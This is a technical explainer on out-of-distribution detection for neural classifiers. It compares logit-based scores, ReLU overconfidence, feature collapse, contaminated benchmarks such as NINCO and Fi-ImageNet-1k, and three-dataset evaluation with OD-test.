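Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) also keep the level of the logits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, they combine the largest logit with some of the next largest, which they select separately for each model. They report an FPR95 on ImageNet 6.73% lower than MaxLogit's.

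### When the level of the logits misleads

The next table shows all these scores for the earlier two inputs and for a third with logits (6, 5, 4). As before, a higher score means the input is more likely OOD.

| OOD score | (9, 2, 1) | (3, −4, −5) | (6, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −MSP | −0.9988 | −0.9988 | −0.665 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| GEN | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2.48 |
| −S at T = 1,000 | −0.3350 | −0.3350 | −0.3337 |
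| −LogitGap | −7.5 | −7.5 | −1.5 |
| MaxLogit | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| Energy | −9.0 | −3.0 | −6.4 |

The first five scores depend only on the differences between logits, so they give the first two inputs the same value and rank the third as the most likely to be out-of-distribution. MaxLogit and energy rank the second input as the most likely.

The correct ranking depends on where the inputs came from. If the second is a house number that the classifier confidently classifies as a dog, only MaxLogit and energy can separate it from the first. But the second might instead be a dim photograph of an ordinary dog, which produced weak features but left no doubt about the label. In that case, if the third is a fox that resembles several known animals, energy wrongly rejects the dog before the fox, while the MSP ranks them correctly.

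A classifier with two classes has only one gap between its logits. MSP, entropy, GEN, LogitGap and ODIN's temperature step therefore rank all inputs identically, so switching between them on a cat-dog classifier gains nothing.

### Cost and dependence on the label set

These scores use logits the classifier has already produced, so they need no second model. Apart from ODIN's extra passes, they need only exponentials, sums or sorting over the K logits, which takes almost no time compared with running the network. Besides the threshold, GEN and LogitGap have a setting for how many classes to include.

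Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, replace the fixed formula with a small model that also takes little compute. They fit an isolation forest to the softmax probabilities for a validation set. The forest splits the data at random and flags points that end up alone after few splits. It can flag any unusual pattern of probabilities, including one with a high maximum.

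All these scores depend on the classifier's list of labels. If the owner of the cat-dog classifier replaces "dog" with 100 breeds, the same photographs of dogs will tend to get lower MSPs. A threshold chosen for the old classifier no longer accepts 95% of ID inputs. Adding a "fox" class makes foxes ID, and the network has to learn a new logit for them. Splitting "dog" into breeds would not affect a standalone autoencoder.

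### Why regression is different

A network that predicts a steering angle has one output and no competing labels. Softmax would turn that output into a probability of 1, as it does with a single known class, and LogitGap would have no gaps to average. The energy would be the predicted angle with its sign reversed, so an angle of 12 degrees would have an energy of −12. A sharp turn to one side would therefore have low energy and an equally sharp turn to the other side would have high energy, although neither is less familiar than the other.

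An engineer can give the network outputs that express uncertainty, for example by dividing the range of angles into 20 intervals. The task then becomes classification, and entropy measures how widely the prediction is spread across the intervals. But entropy doesn't depend on the order of the intervals, so it can be the same for doubt between two neighbouring angles as for doubt between a left turn and a right turn. The network could instead predict a mean and a standard deviation, as the VAE's decoder does for each pixel. The standard deviation would measure how much the correct angle usually varies in similar training situations, so it may be large on a familiar road with several good routes and small on a road the network has never seen.

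### Doubt between known labels

Gap-based scores measure how clearly one known label beats the others, so they are good at finding images that are hard to classify. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, the MSP separated correctly classified from misclassified images with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST and 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Using such a score for OOD detection also requires assuming, as Diers and Pigorsch state, that OOD inputs will produce probabilities that "do not allow for a clear decision".

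Common benchmarks often satisfy this assumption. Most of their ID images are clear examples of one class, and an accurate classifier produces large gaps on nearly all of them. Their OOD images usually come from a separate collection and fit no class well, so the evidence for different labels is mixed. The assumption is less useful when the classifier is often unsure about ID images too. In the tests by Liu, Owens and colleagues, a network that mislabelled 5% of CIFAR-10 images had an FPR95 of 51% with the MSP, and one that mislabelled 24% of CIFAR-100 images had an FPR95 of 80%. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must accept most of the doubtful ones, along with the many OOD images that have similar scores. The larger number of classes in CIFAR-100 may also have contributed.

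In two speech experiments by Hendrycks and Gimpel, the MSP was worse at detecting OOD inputs that caused the classifier little confusion. Background noise more than doubled one network's errors, and the MSP detected each of eight kinds of noise with an AUROC of at least 0.98. On the other network, noise raised the error rate by less than one percentage point, and the AUROC was only 0.68 for restaurant noise and 0.70 for car noise. The networks had different designs, but Hendrycks and Gimpel also attribute the weaker detection to the small rise in errors.

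Near-OOD classes are difficult for a related reason, because they can fit a known label well. Liang, Li and Srikant trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD. FPR95 was 84.1% with the MSP and 81.1% with ODIN, even though ODIN had cut FPR95 by 30 points on CIFAR-10.

Larger classifiers have not removed this difficulty. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 mislabelled images from the ImageNet validation set that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". The researchers tested eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet with 21 detectors, including the MSP, MaxLogit, energy and GEN. A feature-based detector had the lowest FPR95, 64.4%, so those four output scores all accepted at least that share of the OOD images on every classifier.

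## Why are classifiers sometimes confident about unfamiliar inputs?

An output score misses an OOD input when its logits look like those of a familiar input. This can happen far from the training data, where the gaps between logits can grow without limit. It can also happen close to the training data, if the classifier never learned the features that distinguish a new class from a known one.

### Far from the training data

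Suppose a two-class network outputs the logits 2*a* and *a* for an input of size *a*. The logits differ by *a*, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 1 / (1 + e^−*a*), which is 0.73 at *a* = 1 and 0.99995 at *a* = 10. If no training input was larger than 1, the network is most confident on inputs outside the range it was trained on.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost any ReLU classifier is confident about some inputs far from its training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Every region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points.

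Now multiply an input x by a steadily growing number α, so that it moves outward in a straight line. The line can't leave a region and return to it later, because a convex region would also contain the stretch in between. As there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit for class k is

z_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + b_k

where v_k holds the weights for class k in that region and b_k is a constant. The class with the largest v_k · x leads every other class by a gap that grows in proportion to α, so the MSP approaches 1.

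The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect any normally trained network to meet. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLUs and ordinary pooling. It does not cover transformers, because their attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise linear.

Out-of-bounds reconstruction has a similar cause, but here the straight continuation widens the gaps between logits instead of keeping the reconstruction error low.

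Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1,000, as ODIN does, only makes the gap needed for the same confidence 1,000 times larger. Their conclusion is correct for scores that depend only on the gaps between logits, but the energy score also depends on the logits' overall level, which the theorem does not constrain. The table compares the first network with one whose logits are −a and −2a.

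| Logits | Size of input | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a and a | 1 | 0.73 | −2.3 |
| 2a and a | 10 | 0.99995 | −20.0 |
| −a and −2a | 1 | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| −a and −2a | 10 | 0.99995 | 10.0 |

The MSP is the same for both networks. The energy falls with distance in the first network, which makes the input look more familiar, but rises in the second, which clearly marks it as unfamiliar. An engineer can't rely on the energy to rise, because its direction depends on weights trained for another purpose.

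A radial basis function network does not have this fault, because each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. An input far from all the training examples therefore has logits close to zero, and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues describe a similar guarantee of low confidence for neural networks as an important open problem.

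Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To test whether it still matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixels of random-noise images by α until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 for a classifier trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and on every dataset at least 98% of the images still had an MSP above 95%. Valid images can therefore cause the same overconfidence, although cameras are unlikely to produce this kind of noise.

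### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to remove the overconfidence through training. Their first method, CEDA, fills half of each training batch with smoothed noise and penalizes the network for giving any class a high probability on it. Their second method, ACET, changes each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to search for the version on which the network is most confident, then applies the penalty to that version.

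These are the AUROCs of the MSP with CIFAR-10 as ID:

| OOD images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |

Both methods greatly improved the detection of noise and house numbers, and neither increased the error rate on CIFAR-10. But neither improved the detection of photographs of new classes, which look much more like the training images than noise does. The original fault also remained. After ACET, the CIFAR-10 classifier still reached 99.9% confidence on enlarged noise, at a median α of 45.3, and the CIFAR-100 classifier did so at 9.9, the same value as before.

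### Features the classifier never learned

A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart. If the labels include "cat" and "truck" but not "dog", fur is a useful feature, but the differences between cats and dogs are not useful. The network may then map dogs to the same hidden features as cats, a failure known as feature collapse.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. The network labelled 95% of its test images correctly, yet its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A feature-based detector using the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. Output scores can't recover information missing from the features, because the network computes its logits from them. In another test, a small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

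A classifier's output may omit information that is plainly visible in the image. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested a vision transformer on photographs of the Galápagos fur seal. The 1,000 ImageNet classes include "sea lion" but no fur seal, and an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted every fur seal photograph. A transformer trained to use the labels of ImageNet-21k, which has nearly 22,000 classes, labelled 92% of the photographs "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion". The first transformer had also learned from ImageNet-21k before its final training on the 1,000 classes, but its final set of labels could not represent the difference between the two animals.

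Li and colleagues tried to measure how much information is missing from the features of ImageNet classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21k photographs whose classes are not among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The linear classifier was trained on labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. Even with features from the largest network they tested, a transformer trained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier's AUROC was below 0.95.

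Their claim that this shortfall is irreducible for any method that uses the features is too strong, because their test classifier could only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. But a practical detector doesn't have the OOD examples that the linear classifier had, so its task is harder.

### When all the training images are of one kind

Feature collapse can also hide much larger differences than the one between two seals. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) study classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as medical scans or satellite pictures. They divide each input x into class features, which predict the label y, and domain features x_d, which show what kind of image it is, and assume that the two are independent.

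Their theorem uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero if it reveals nothing. In an idealised model, training chooses the hidden representation z that minimises

L = I(x; z) − β × I(z; y)

The first term penalises all the information z carries about the input, and the second rewards the information z carries about the label. Suppose z already contains everything that predicts the label. Storing one more bit about the domain would increase the penalty by one bit and leave the reward unchanged, so the best z stores nothing about the domain and I(x_d; z) = 0. For example, a classifier that recognises dinosaurs by shape might accept Barney, a purple cartoon dinosaur, because colour never mattered in training.

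Ordinary training doesn't minimise this loss exactly, and Yang, Kar and colleagues accept that a real network may keep some domain information. Their measurements suggest that the collapse is partial. Classifiers trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on MNIST digits, which look nothing like scans. Random guessing would give 95%, so the networks had kept some information about the difference, but far too little to detect the digits reliably.

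The next table compares two networks that were first trained on varied images. Only one was then trained further on a single domain.

| Network | FPR95, OOD from other domains | FPR95, new classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on one domain | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| No further training | 0.9% | 79.7% |

The further training helped with new classes but made images from other domains harder to detect. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore keep an unchanged copy of a pretrained network as a filter. It rejects any input whose features are unusually far from those of the training images, and a detector built on the trained classifier checks the rest. They report that this solves the problem.

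They also argue that an autoencoder may keep domain information because it trains without labels, but will struggle to detect new classes within the domain. Keeping domain information doesn't guarantee detection, though, because simple images from another domain can still get low reconstruction errors. For example, autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed images of house numbers with low error.

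### Doubt about the label

Even with all the right features, output-based detection would still use uncertainty about the label as a measure of unfamiliarity, which Li and colleagues consider a fundamental flaw. They tested ImageNet classifiers for the two resulting errors, which are rejecting ambiguous in-distribution images and accepting out-of-distribution images that the classifier labels confidently.

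Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor on a desk. Li and colleagues used existing human annotations, which list every label that fits each image, to pick out the images with more than one label. Classifiers were much less certain about these than about other ID images. When only these images were used as ID and ImageNet-OOD as OOD, the AUROC of the output scores was only about 0.6. These images are still ID, so a detector that rejects them is raising false alarms.

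Li and colleagues used "Striped", a class in a collection of texture photographs, as an example of the opposite error. The output scores performed about as well as guessing because the classifiers were as confident about these photographs as about ID images. An earlier finding by Bitterwolf and colleagues casts doubt on this example, because photographs in the class often show zebras. "Zebra" is an ImageNet label, so classifiers are right to be confident about those photographs.

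It is hard to say how much of the failure the zebras explain. If the classifiers were about as confident on zebras as on an average ID image, the zebras alone could not lower a good detector's AUROC to 0.5. But zebras may be unusually easy to recognise. If they made up half the class and had an AUROC of 0.2, the genuine OOD images could have an AUROC of 0.8 and the average would still be 0.5.

A broader test doesn't depend on one class. Li and colleagues measured FPR95 for 14 networks, with ImageNet as ID and three OOD datasets. The MSP averaged 66.5%, and the other output scores averaged over 60%. These are some of the results:

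| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, MaxLogit | Textures, MSP | Textures, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ViT-G/14 (DINOv2) | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

The last network, the transformer trained on internet-scale data, did best on both datasets but still accepted a large share of the OOD images.

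Li and colleagues found similar results for text. They used BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for four output scores, no better than guessing. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, FPR95 was 83% to 88% in their detailed results but above 92% in their main text.

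The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data. The difference between the two datasets is mainly a covariate shift, which most OOD detectors are not meant to flag. QNLI is a different task, so it is a fairer test of whether the scores can identify unsuitable inputs.

### What the test images really contain

The zebras are one example of a wider problem in tests that use ImageNet as ID: the OOD datasets can contain ID objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of several popular OOD datasets for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Among the images they could judge clearly, they found such objects in 59.5% of those from Places, 57.0% from Species, 25.6% from Textures and 2.5% from a set of iNaturalist plant photographs.

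When out-of-distribution test images contain objects from the training classes, this contamination penalises good classifiers. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background. Oranges are an ImageNet class, but the model's confidence counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as correctly rejecting the image.

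This contamination could greatly inflate the error rates above. On Textures, a detector that correctly accepted 95% of the contaminated images would have a measured FPR95 of about 24% even if it rejected every genuine OOD image. If the detector in the last row of the table, with an FPR95 of 34.4%, accepted contaminated images at that rate, its true rate on genuine OOD images would be only about 14%. Contamination is much less of a concern for ImageNet-OOD, where every image was inspected to remove ID objects, and the output scores did worse there than on Textures.

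For a cleaner test, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 OOD classes. They checked each photograph themselves and discarded the doubtful ones. Results varied widely by class. With a pretrained vision transformer, the MSP accepted as in-distribution 22% of photographs of the sky, 81% of doughnuts (which the network tends to classify as bagels) and 90% of cat-faced spiders (which it tends to classify as barn spiders).

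NINCO also comes with 17 "unit tests", sets of simple artificial images that any detector should reject. One set consists of plain black images, like those from a covered or broken camera. The MSP rejected all of them on the three networks for which Bitterwolf and colleagues give detailed results. Two detectors that use hidden features, Mahalanobis distance and ViM, accepted every black image on two of those networks. A ReLU autoencoder without biases would accept them too. The MSP did worse on a different artificial pattern, accepting 60.5% of the images on one network and 13.5% on another.

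Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest of these tests. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, their most accurate ImageNet classifier, with the best detector for each dataset. FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. With only 655 images, chance could shift the last figure by about four points, far too little to explain the difference.

The choice of images explains much of this. All are mislabelled ImageNet photographs, and more than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed or species. The dataset therefore measures how detectors handle near-OOD images that are difficult even for people. It provides little evidence of how often such images turn up in use.

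### Clipping activations

ReAct is a repair for networks that an OOD input can fool through a few abnormally strong features. It limits each activation h in the last hidden layer to a maximum r and computes the energy score from what remains:

h′ = min(h, r)

Suppose a class's logit is the sum of four activations, and the other classes have logits near zero. An in-distribution (ID) input with activations (2, 2, 2, 2) has a logit of 8. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input with activations (10, 0, 0, 0) has a logit of 10, so it looks more familiar to a detector that relies on logits. Capping each activation at r = 2 leaves the ID input's logit at 8 but lowers the OOD input's to 2. This doesn't require retraining the classifier, but the detector must have access to its hidden layer.

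Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ReAct on 26 networks, setting the clipping threshold r so that it affected 1% of the activations on training images. They averaged FPR95 over the 64 classes in NINCO. Compared with energy alone, clipping lowered FPR95 on 19 networks, by about six points at most. It raised FPR95 on the other seven, including from 54.1% to 89.8% on an EfficientNetV2 and from 77.9% to 97.4% on a ResNet-50, which is worse than guessing. ReAct did better than the plain MSP on only 14 of the 26 networks, so an engineer would have to test it on their own network, which requires OOD examples.

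### Outlier exposure

CEDA is a form of outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a set of sample OOD images. Researchers usually choose real photographs rather than noise. The loss has two parts:

L = (loss on ID images) + α × (loss on outliers, with 1/K as the target for every class)

Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 alone and another on CIFAR-10 plus outlier photographs, a method called outlier exposure, and averaged three runs of each. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look nothing like the outlier photographs.

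The training also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images. On images with a covariate shift, accuracy fell by more than 10% across the datasets Li and colleagues tested, which contained corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of similar objects from other collections. They attribute the loss to the training because it teaches the network to be unsure about a wide range of images, which may include a slightly blurred cat.

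Some researchers see a conflict between classifying images and detecting unfamiliar ones with the same outputs. Engineers design image classifiers to ignore changes of position, lighting and style, so making the outputs signal such changes works against that design. How much this reduces classification accuracy seems to depend on the outliers used in training. The noise that Hein and colleagues used did not raise the error rate on CIFAR-10, though that rate was measured only on ordinary test images.

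### Ensembles

An ensemble trains several classifiers on the same task and measures how far they disagree. Entropy can separate this disagreement from doubt that all the members share:

disagreement = (entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the predictions)

Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and two classifiers both give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5). The average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. For an unfamiliar animal, one classifier might give (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The average is again (0.5, 0.5), but each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. The disagreement therefore distinguishes two cases in which the average prediction has the same MSP, 0.5.

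Li and colleagues object to using disagreement between classifiers to detect OOD inputs, although it seems to answer the complaint about label doubt. They argue that disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. As the amount of ID data grows, the range of plausible parameters narrows and the classifiers disagree less. With unlimited data they would not disagree at all, even though OOD inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that has a distribution of possible weights in its last layer. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, until the classifier detected OOD inputs about as well as one with a single set of weights.

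The argument assumes that the data determine a single solution, which is reasonable for one layer on top of fixed features, as in the illustration. Whole networks can give the same answers on all ID images while relying on different features. For example, one network might separate cats from dogs by their ears and another by their muzzles. However many ordinary cats and dogs they were trained on, the two could still disagree about a fox. More ID data therefore doesn't necessarily remove all disagreement on OOD inputs, but nothing guarantees that the ensemble members will disagree on the inputs that matter.

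### An "unknown" class

A more direct approach is to add an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of an OOD class. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class works if its training examples are typical of the unfamiliar inputs the detector will receive, but Li and colleagues point out that in a task such as driving, those inputs are different each time.

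Models that match images with text, such as CLIP, offer a cheaper way to add classes, because a new class requires only a name. In a method called NegLabel, a detector compares the image with the names of the ID classes and with a long list of other names. The OOD score rises as more of the image's total similarity goes to the other names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists with eight such models on Fi-ImageNet-1k:

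| Extra names | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven output scores for each model) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 words chosen from a general dictionary | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the ID classes, written by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the OOD classes | 13.8% |

The method in the last row can't be used as a detector in practice, because nobody knows the right names in advance. But its result shows that these models had already learned the features needed to recognise most of the images, including many that people had mislabelled. For these models, the obstacle is the list of classes rather than feature collapse. The result also supports Li and colleagues' wider point that a detector needs some information about what OOD inputs will look like. A list of close relatives provides part of that information, while dictionary words chosen to be far from every ID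 class provide very little.

### Larger models and pretraining

Networks pretrained on a larger and more varied dataset tend to learn more features, so they should be less prone to feature collapse. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several architectures on NINCO, with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The figures are FPR95, averaged over the 64 classes.

| Network | MSP, no pretraining | MSP, pretrained | Energy, no pretraining | Energy, pretrained |
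|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7% | 47.2% | 89.1% | 43.3% |
| ViT-B | 69.5% | 51.9% | 68.1% | 36.9% |
| Swin V2-B | 69.9% | 51.1% | 72.2% | 40.0% |
| BiT | 78.8% | 67.8% | 82.9% | 63.2% |

Pretraining improved detection with both the MSP and energy scores on every network in the table, and it helped energy more. Energy did worse than the MSP on 11 of the 12 networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested without pretraining, but better on eight of the nine with ImageNet-21k pretraining. A ranking of output scores from one set of classifiers may therefore be wrong for another.

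Pretraining might appear to help more than it does if the pretraining images included the OOD classes. Li and colleagues noticed a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of those OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for the same effect in NINCO by separating the classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k from those that don't. Pretraining helped both groups about equally, so familiarity with the test classes doesn't seem to explain the gain there.

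The kind of pretraining also matters, and better classification doesn't guarantee better detection. A vision transformer that started from CLIP and then trained on ImageNet was slightly more accurate than the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k (86.6% against 86.0%), but its FPR95 with the MSP was ten points higher, at 61.9%.

Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining is useful, but deny that scale can fix a score that measures the wrong thing. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, increasing network size added useful features only very slowly. They acknowledge that simple scores such as the MSP remain highly competitive, even on newer benchmarks. Their argument shows that some errors are unavoidable, but the number depends on how often ID inputs are ambiguous, how closely the OOD inputs resemble known classes and how the classifier was trained. On NINCO, energy on the pretrained ViT-B had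 the lowest average FPR95 of any score that used only the logits, at 36.9%. This is about half the MSP's rate on a ResNet-50 without pretraining, but it still means accepting more than one in three OOD photographs.

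## Which family does better on the same image tests?

Neither family did better in every test that used the same images for both. Autoencoders were almost perfect when the ID images were handwritten digits, but output scores often did better when the ID images were more varied. Which did better also depended on which OOD images the researchers chose, how they set the threshold and whether they wanted ambiguous images flagged.

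### Tuning and testing on the same OOD images

Almost every detector has something to tune, even if only the threshold. Tuning a detector on the same OOD dataset used to test it gives it an advantage it would not have in use, where nobody knows what the OOD inputs will look like.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, measured how large this advantage can be. They trained ordinary two-class classifiers to separate ID images from one OOD dataset. The classifiers were almost perfect on those two datasets, but their average accuracy fell to 68% when a third dataset replaced the OOD images. Half of the test images were ID, so guessing would give 50%. If a classifier still accepted every ID image, 68% accuracy would mean it caught only 36% of the new OOD images.

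For example, a classifier could separate handwritten digits from photographs just by checking whether most of the image is black. That rule would not distinguish the digits from printed letters on a black background.

A detector with only one or two settings can adapt less to particular OOD images, but adapting still gives it an advantage, as it did for ODIN in its original tests.

### Three datasets instead of two

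To remove this advantage, Shafaei and colleagues proposed OD-test, which uses three datasets. The researcher trains a model on the first, the ID dataset, then chooses the detector's threshold and any other settings to separate held-out ID images from the second dataset as accurately as possible. The test measures how accurately the detector separates further ID images from the third dataset. For example, a researcher might use CIFAR-10 to train a classifier, random noise to set its MSP threshold, and handwritten digits to test it.

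Six datasets took turns as the ID data:

| ID dataset | Content | Pixels | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28 | 10 | 50,000 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing | 28 × 28 | 10 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 32 × 32 | 10 | 40,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs | 32 × 32 | 100 | 40,000 |
| TinyImageNet | Photographs | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 |
| STL-10 | Photographs | 96 × 96 | 10 | 5,000 |

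The OOD images came from the same datasets, as well as from a set of printed letters and two kinds of random noise. Shafaei and colleagues resized the OOD images to match the ID ones and left out any classes the two datasets shared.

Shafaei and colleagues ran each method on 308 combinations of an ID dataset, an OOD dataset for tuning and a different OOD dataset for testing. The usual two-dataset test, with one ID and one OOD dataset, would have given only 46. Each ID dataset had at most eight possible OOD datasets. With eight, there are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to choose one for tuning and another for testing, and with seven there are 42. The total of 308 matches four ID datasets with eight OOD datasets each and two with seven (4 × 56 + 2 × 42). The two with seven are probably CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share nearly all their classes.

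### From digits to photographs

With MNIST as the ID data, a threshold on an autoencoder's reconstruction error was almost perfectly accurate, but its accuracy dropped quickly on the more complex datasets. ODIN was the most accurate method on the larger images, ahead of the autoencoder and plain MSP. This is stronger evidence for ODIN than its original tests, because it was tuned and tested on different OOD images.

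Even so, every method's average accuracy on the larger images was only between 60% and 78%. For a detector that accepts 95% of ID images, an accuracy of 78% means catching 61% of OOD images, and an accuracy of 60% means catching only 25%.

The autoencoder did well on MNIST partly because of the choice of OOD data. Clothing, photographs and noise all contain more detail than a handwritten digit, and autoencoders tend to have higher errors on detailed images, whether or not those images resemble the training data. With STL-10 as ID, many of the OOD images were simpler than the ID ones. Resizing probably widened this gap, because enlarging a digit from 28 to 96 pixels across adds no detail and makes the image smoother by spreading its edges over more pixels. Part of the decline on larger photographs may therefore come from resizing the OOD images.

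More varied ID data also made detection harder. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and number of training images, but all the methods Shafaei and colleagues discuss were much less accurate on CIFAR-100, except one based on nearest neighbours. Output scores could be less accurate simply because the classifier divides probability among more labels. But the autoencoder also did worse, and it doesn't use labels, so the greater variety of the images must matter too.

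Shafaei and colleagues also shrank the TinyImageNet and STL-10 images, and inferred from their autoencoder tests that the smaller versions were easier. But overall, they found that accuracy depended more on the number of classes, which they treat as a rough measure of variety, than on the number of pixels.

The nearest-neighbour method, which belongs to neither family, compares an image pixel by pixel with the training images and rejects it if even the closest ones are too different. Using just one neighbour, it was more accurate on average than the MSP, but it did little better than guessing on the larger photographs. Measuring the distance between autoencoder codes instead of pixels made it less accurate. So codes from an ordinary autoencoder are not always better for detection than the original pixels, although adding a latent distance to reconstruction error helped in the single-digit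 MNIST tests of 2018.

### The choice of model

Shafaei and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained with binary cross-entropy gave better detection on average than the same network design trained with squared error. Yong and colleagues found the opposite with clothing as ID and digits as OOD. Both results can hold because the first is an average over many combinations of datasets and the second comes from a single pair. But a researcher who chose the loss using only that pair could get a worse detector for most of the others.

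Output scores also depend on the classifier, or backbone, that produces the logits. Shafaei and colleagues tested two designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The ResNets were better at classifying images on average, but both the MSP and ODIN detected OOD images more accurately with VGG. The choice of backbone affected ODIN less than the MSP, and each score had at least one dataset on which VGG did no better.

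A standalone autoencoder gets the same result whichever classifier it is used with. If its accuracy falls between the MSP's accuracy on two classifiers, which family does better depends on the classifier. The choice of classifier may matter more with newer ones, given how much pretraining improved the energy score in the NINCO tests. OD-test's rankings from 2018 therefore apply to the networks of that time, and its autoencoders are also dated compared with diffusion models.

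### A threshold may not transfer

OD-test measures accuracy at a fixed threshold, while most other studies report AUROC, which needs no threshold. The two measures can give very different results for the same detector. Suppose a detector gives ID images scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, random noise scores of 50 to 60, and photographs of new objects scores of 15 to 25. A researcher who tunes the threshold on noise could choose any value between 10 and 50, since all of them separate noise from ID images perfectly. A threshold of 30 would miss every photograph of a new object, even though the detector's AUROC on those photographs is perfect.

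| Threshold | How the researcher chose it | Accuracy on noise | Accuracy on new objects | AUROC on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Midway between ID images and noise | 100% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 9.5 | Accepts 95% of ID images | 97.5% | 97.5% | 1.0 |

The detector ranks every new object above every ID image, but with a threshold of 30 it accepts all the new objects. The threshold causes this error, and an engineer could avoid it by using held-out ID images to set the threshold.

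A low accuracy in OD-test can therefore mean that a detector ranks images badly, that its threshold doesn't suit the new OOD images, or both. An accuracy of 78% is not comparable with an AUROC of 0.78. Accuracy has the advantage of measuring the decisions a working system would make, whereas a high AUROC doesn't show that anyone could find a good threshold.

### Four kinds of difficult image

OD-test doesn't separate different reasons for raising an alarm. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, did so by testing 16 detectors on four kinds of image:

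- **Ambiguous** images could reasonably belong to either of two known classes.
- **Adversarial** images contain small changes designed to make a classifier choose the wrong label.
- **Corrupted** images have ordinary faults that leave the correct label unchanged.
- **Invalid** images have no correct label among the known classes. The digit classifier received clothing, and the clothing classifier received digits.

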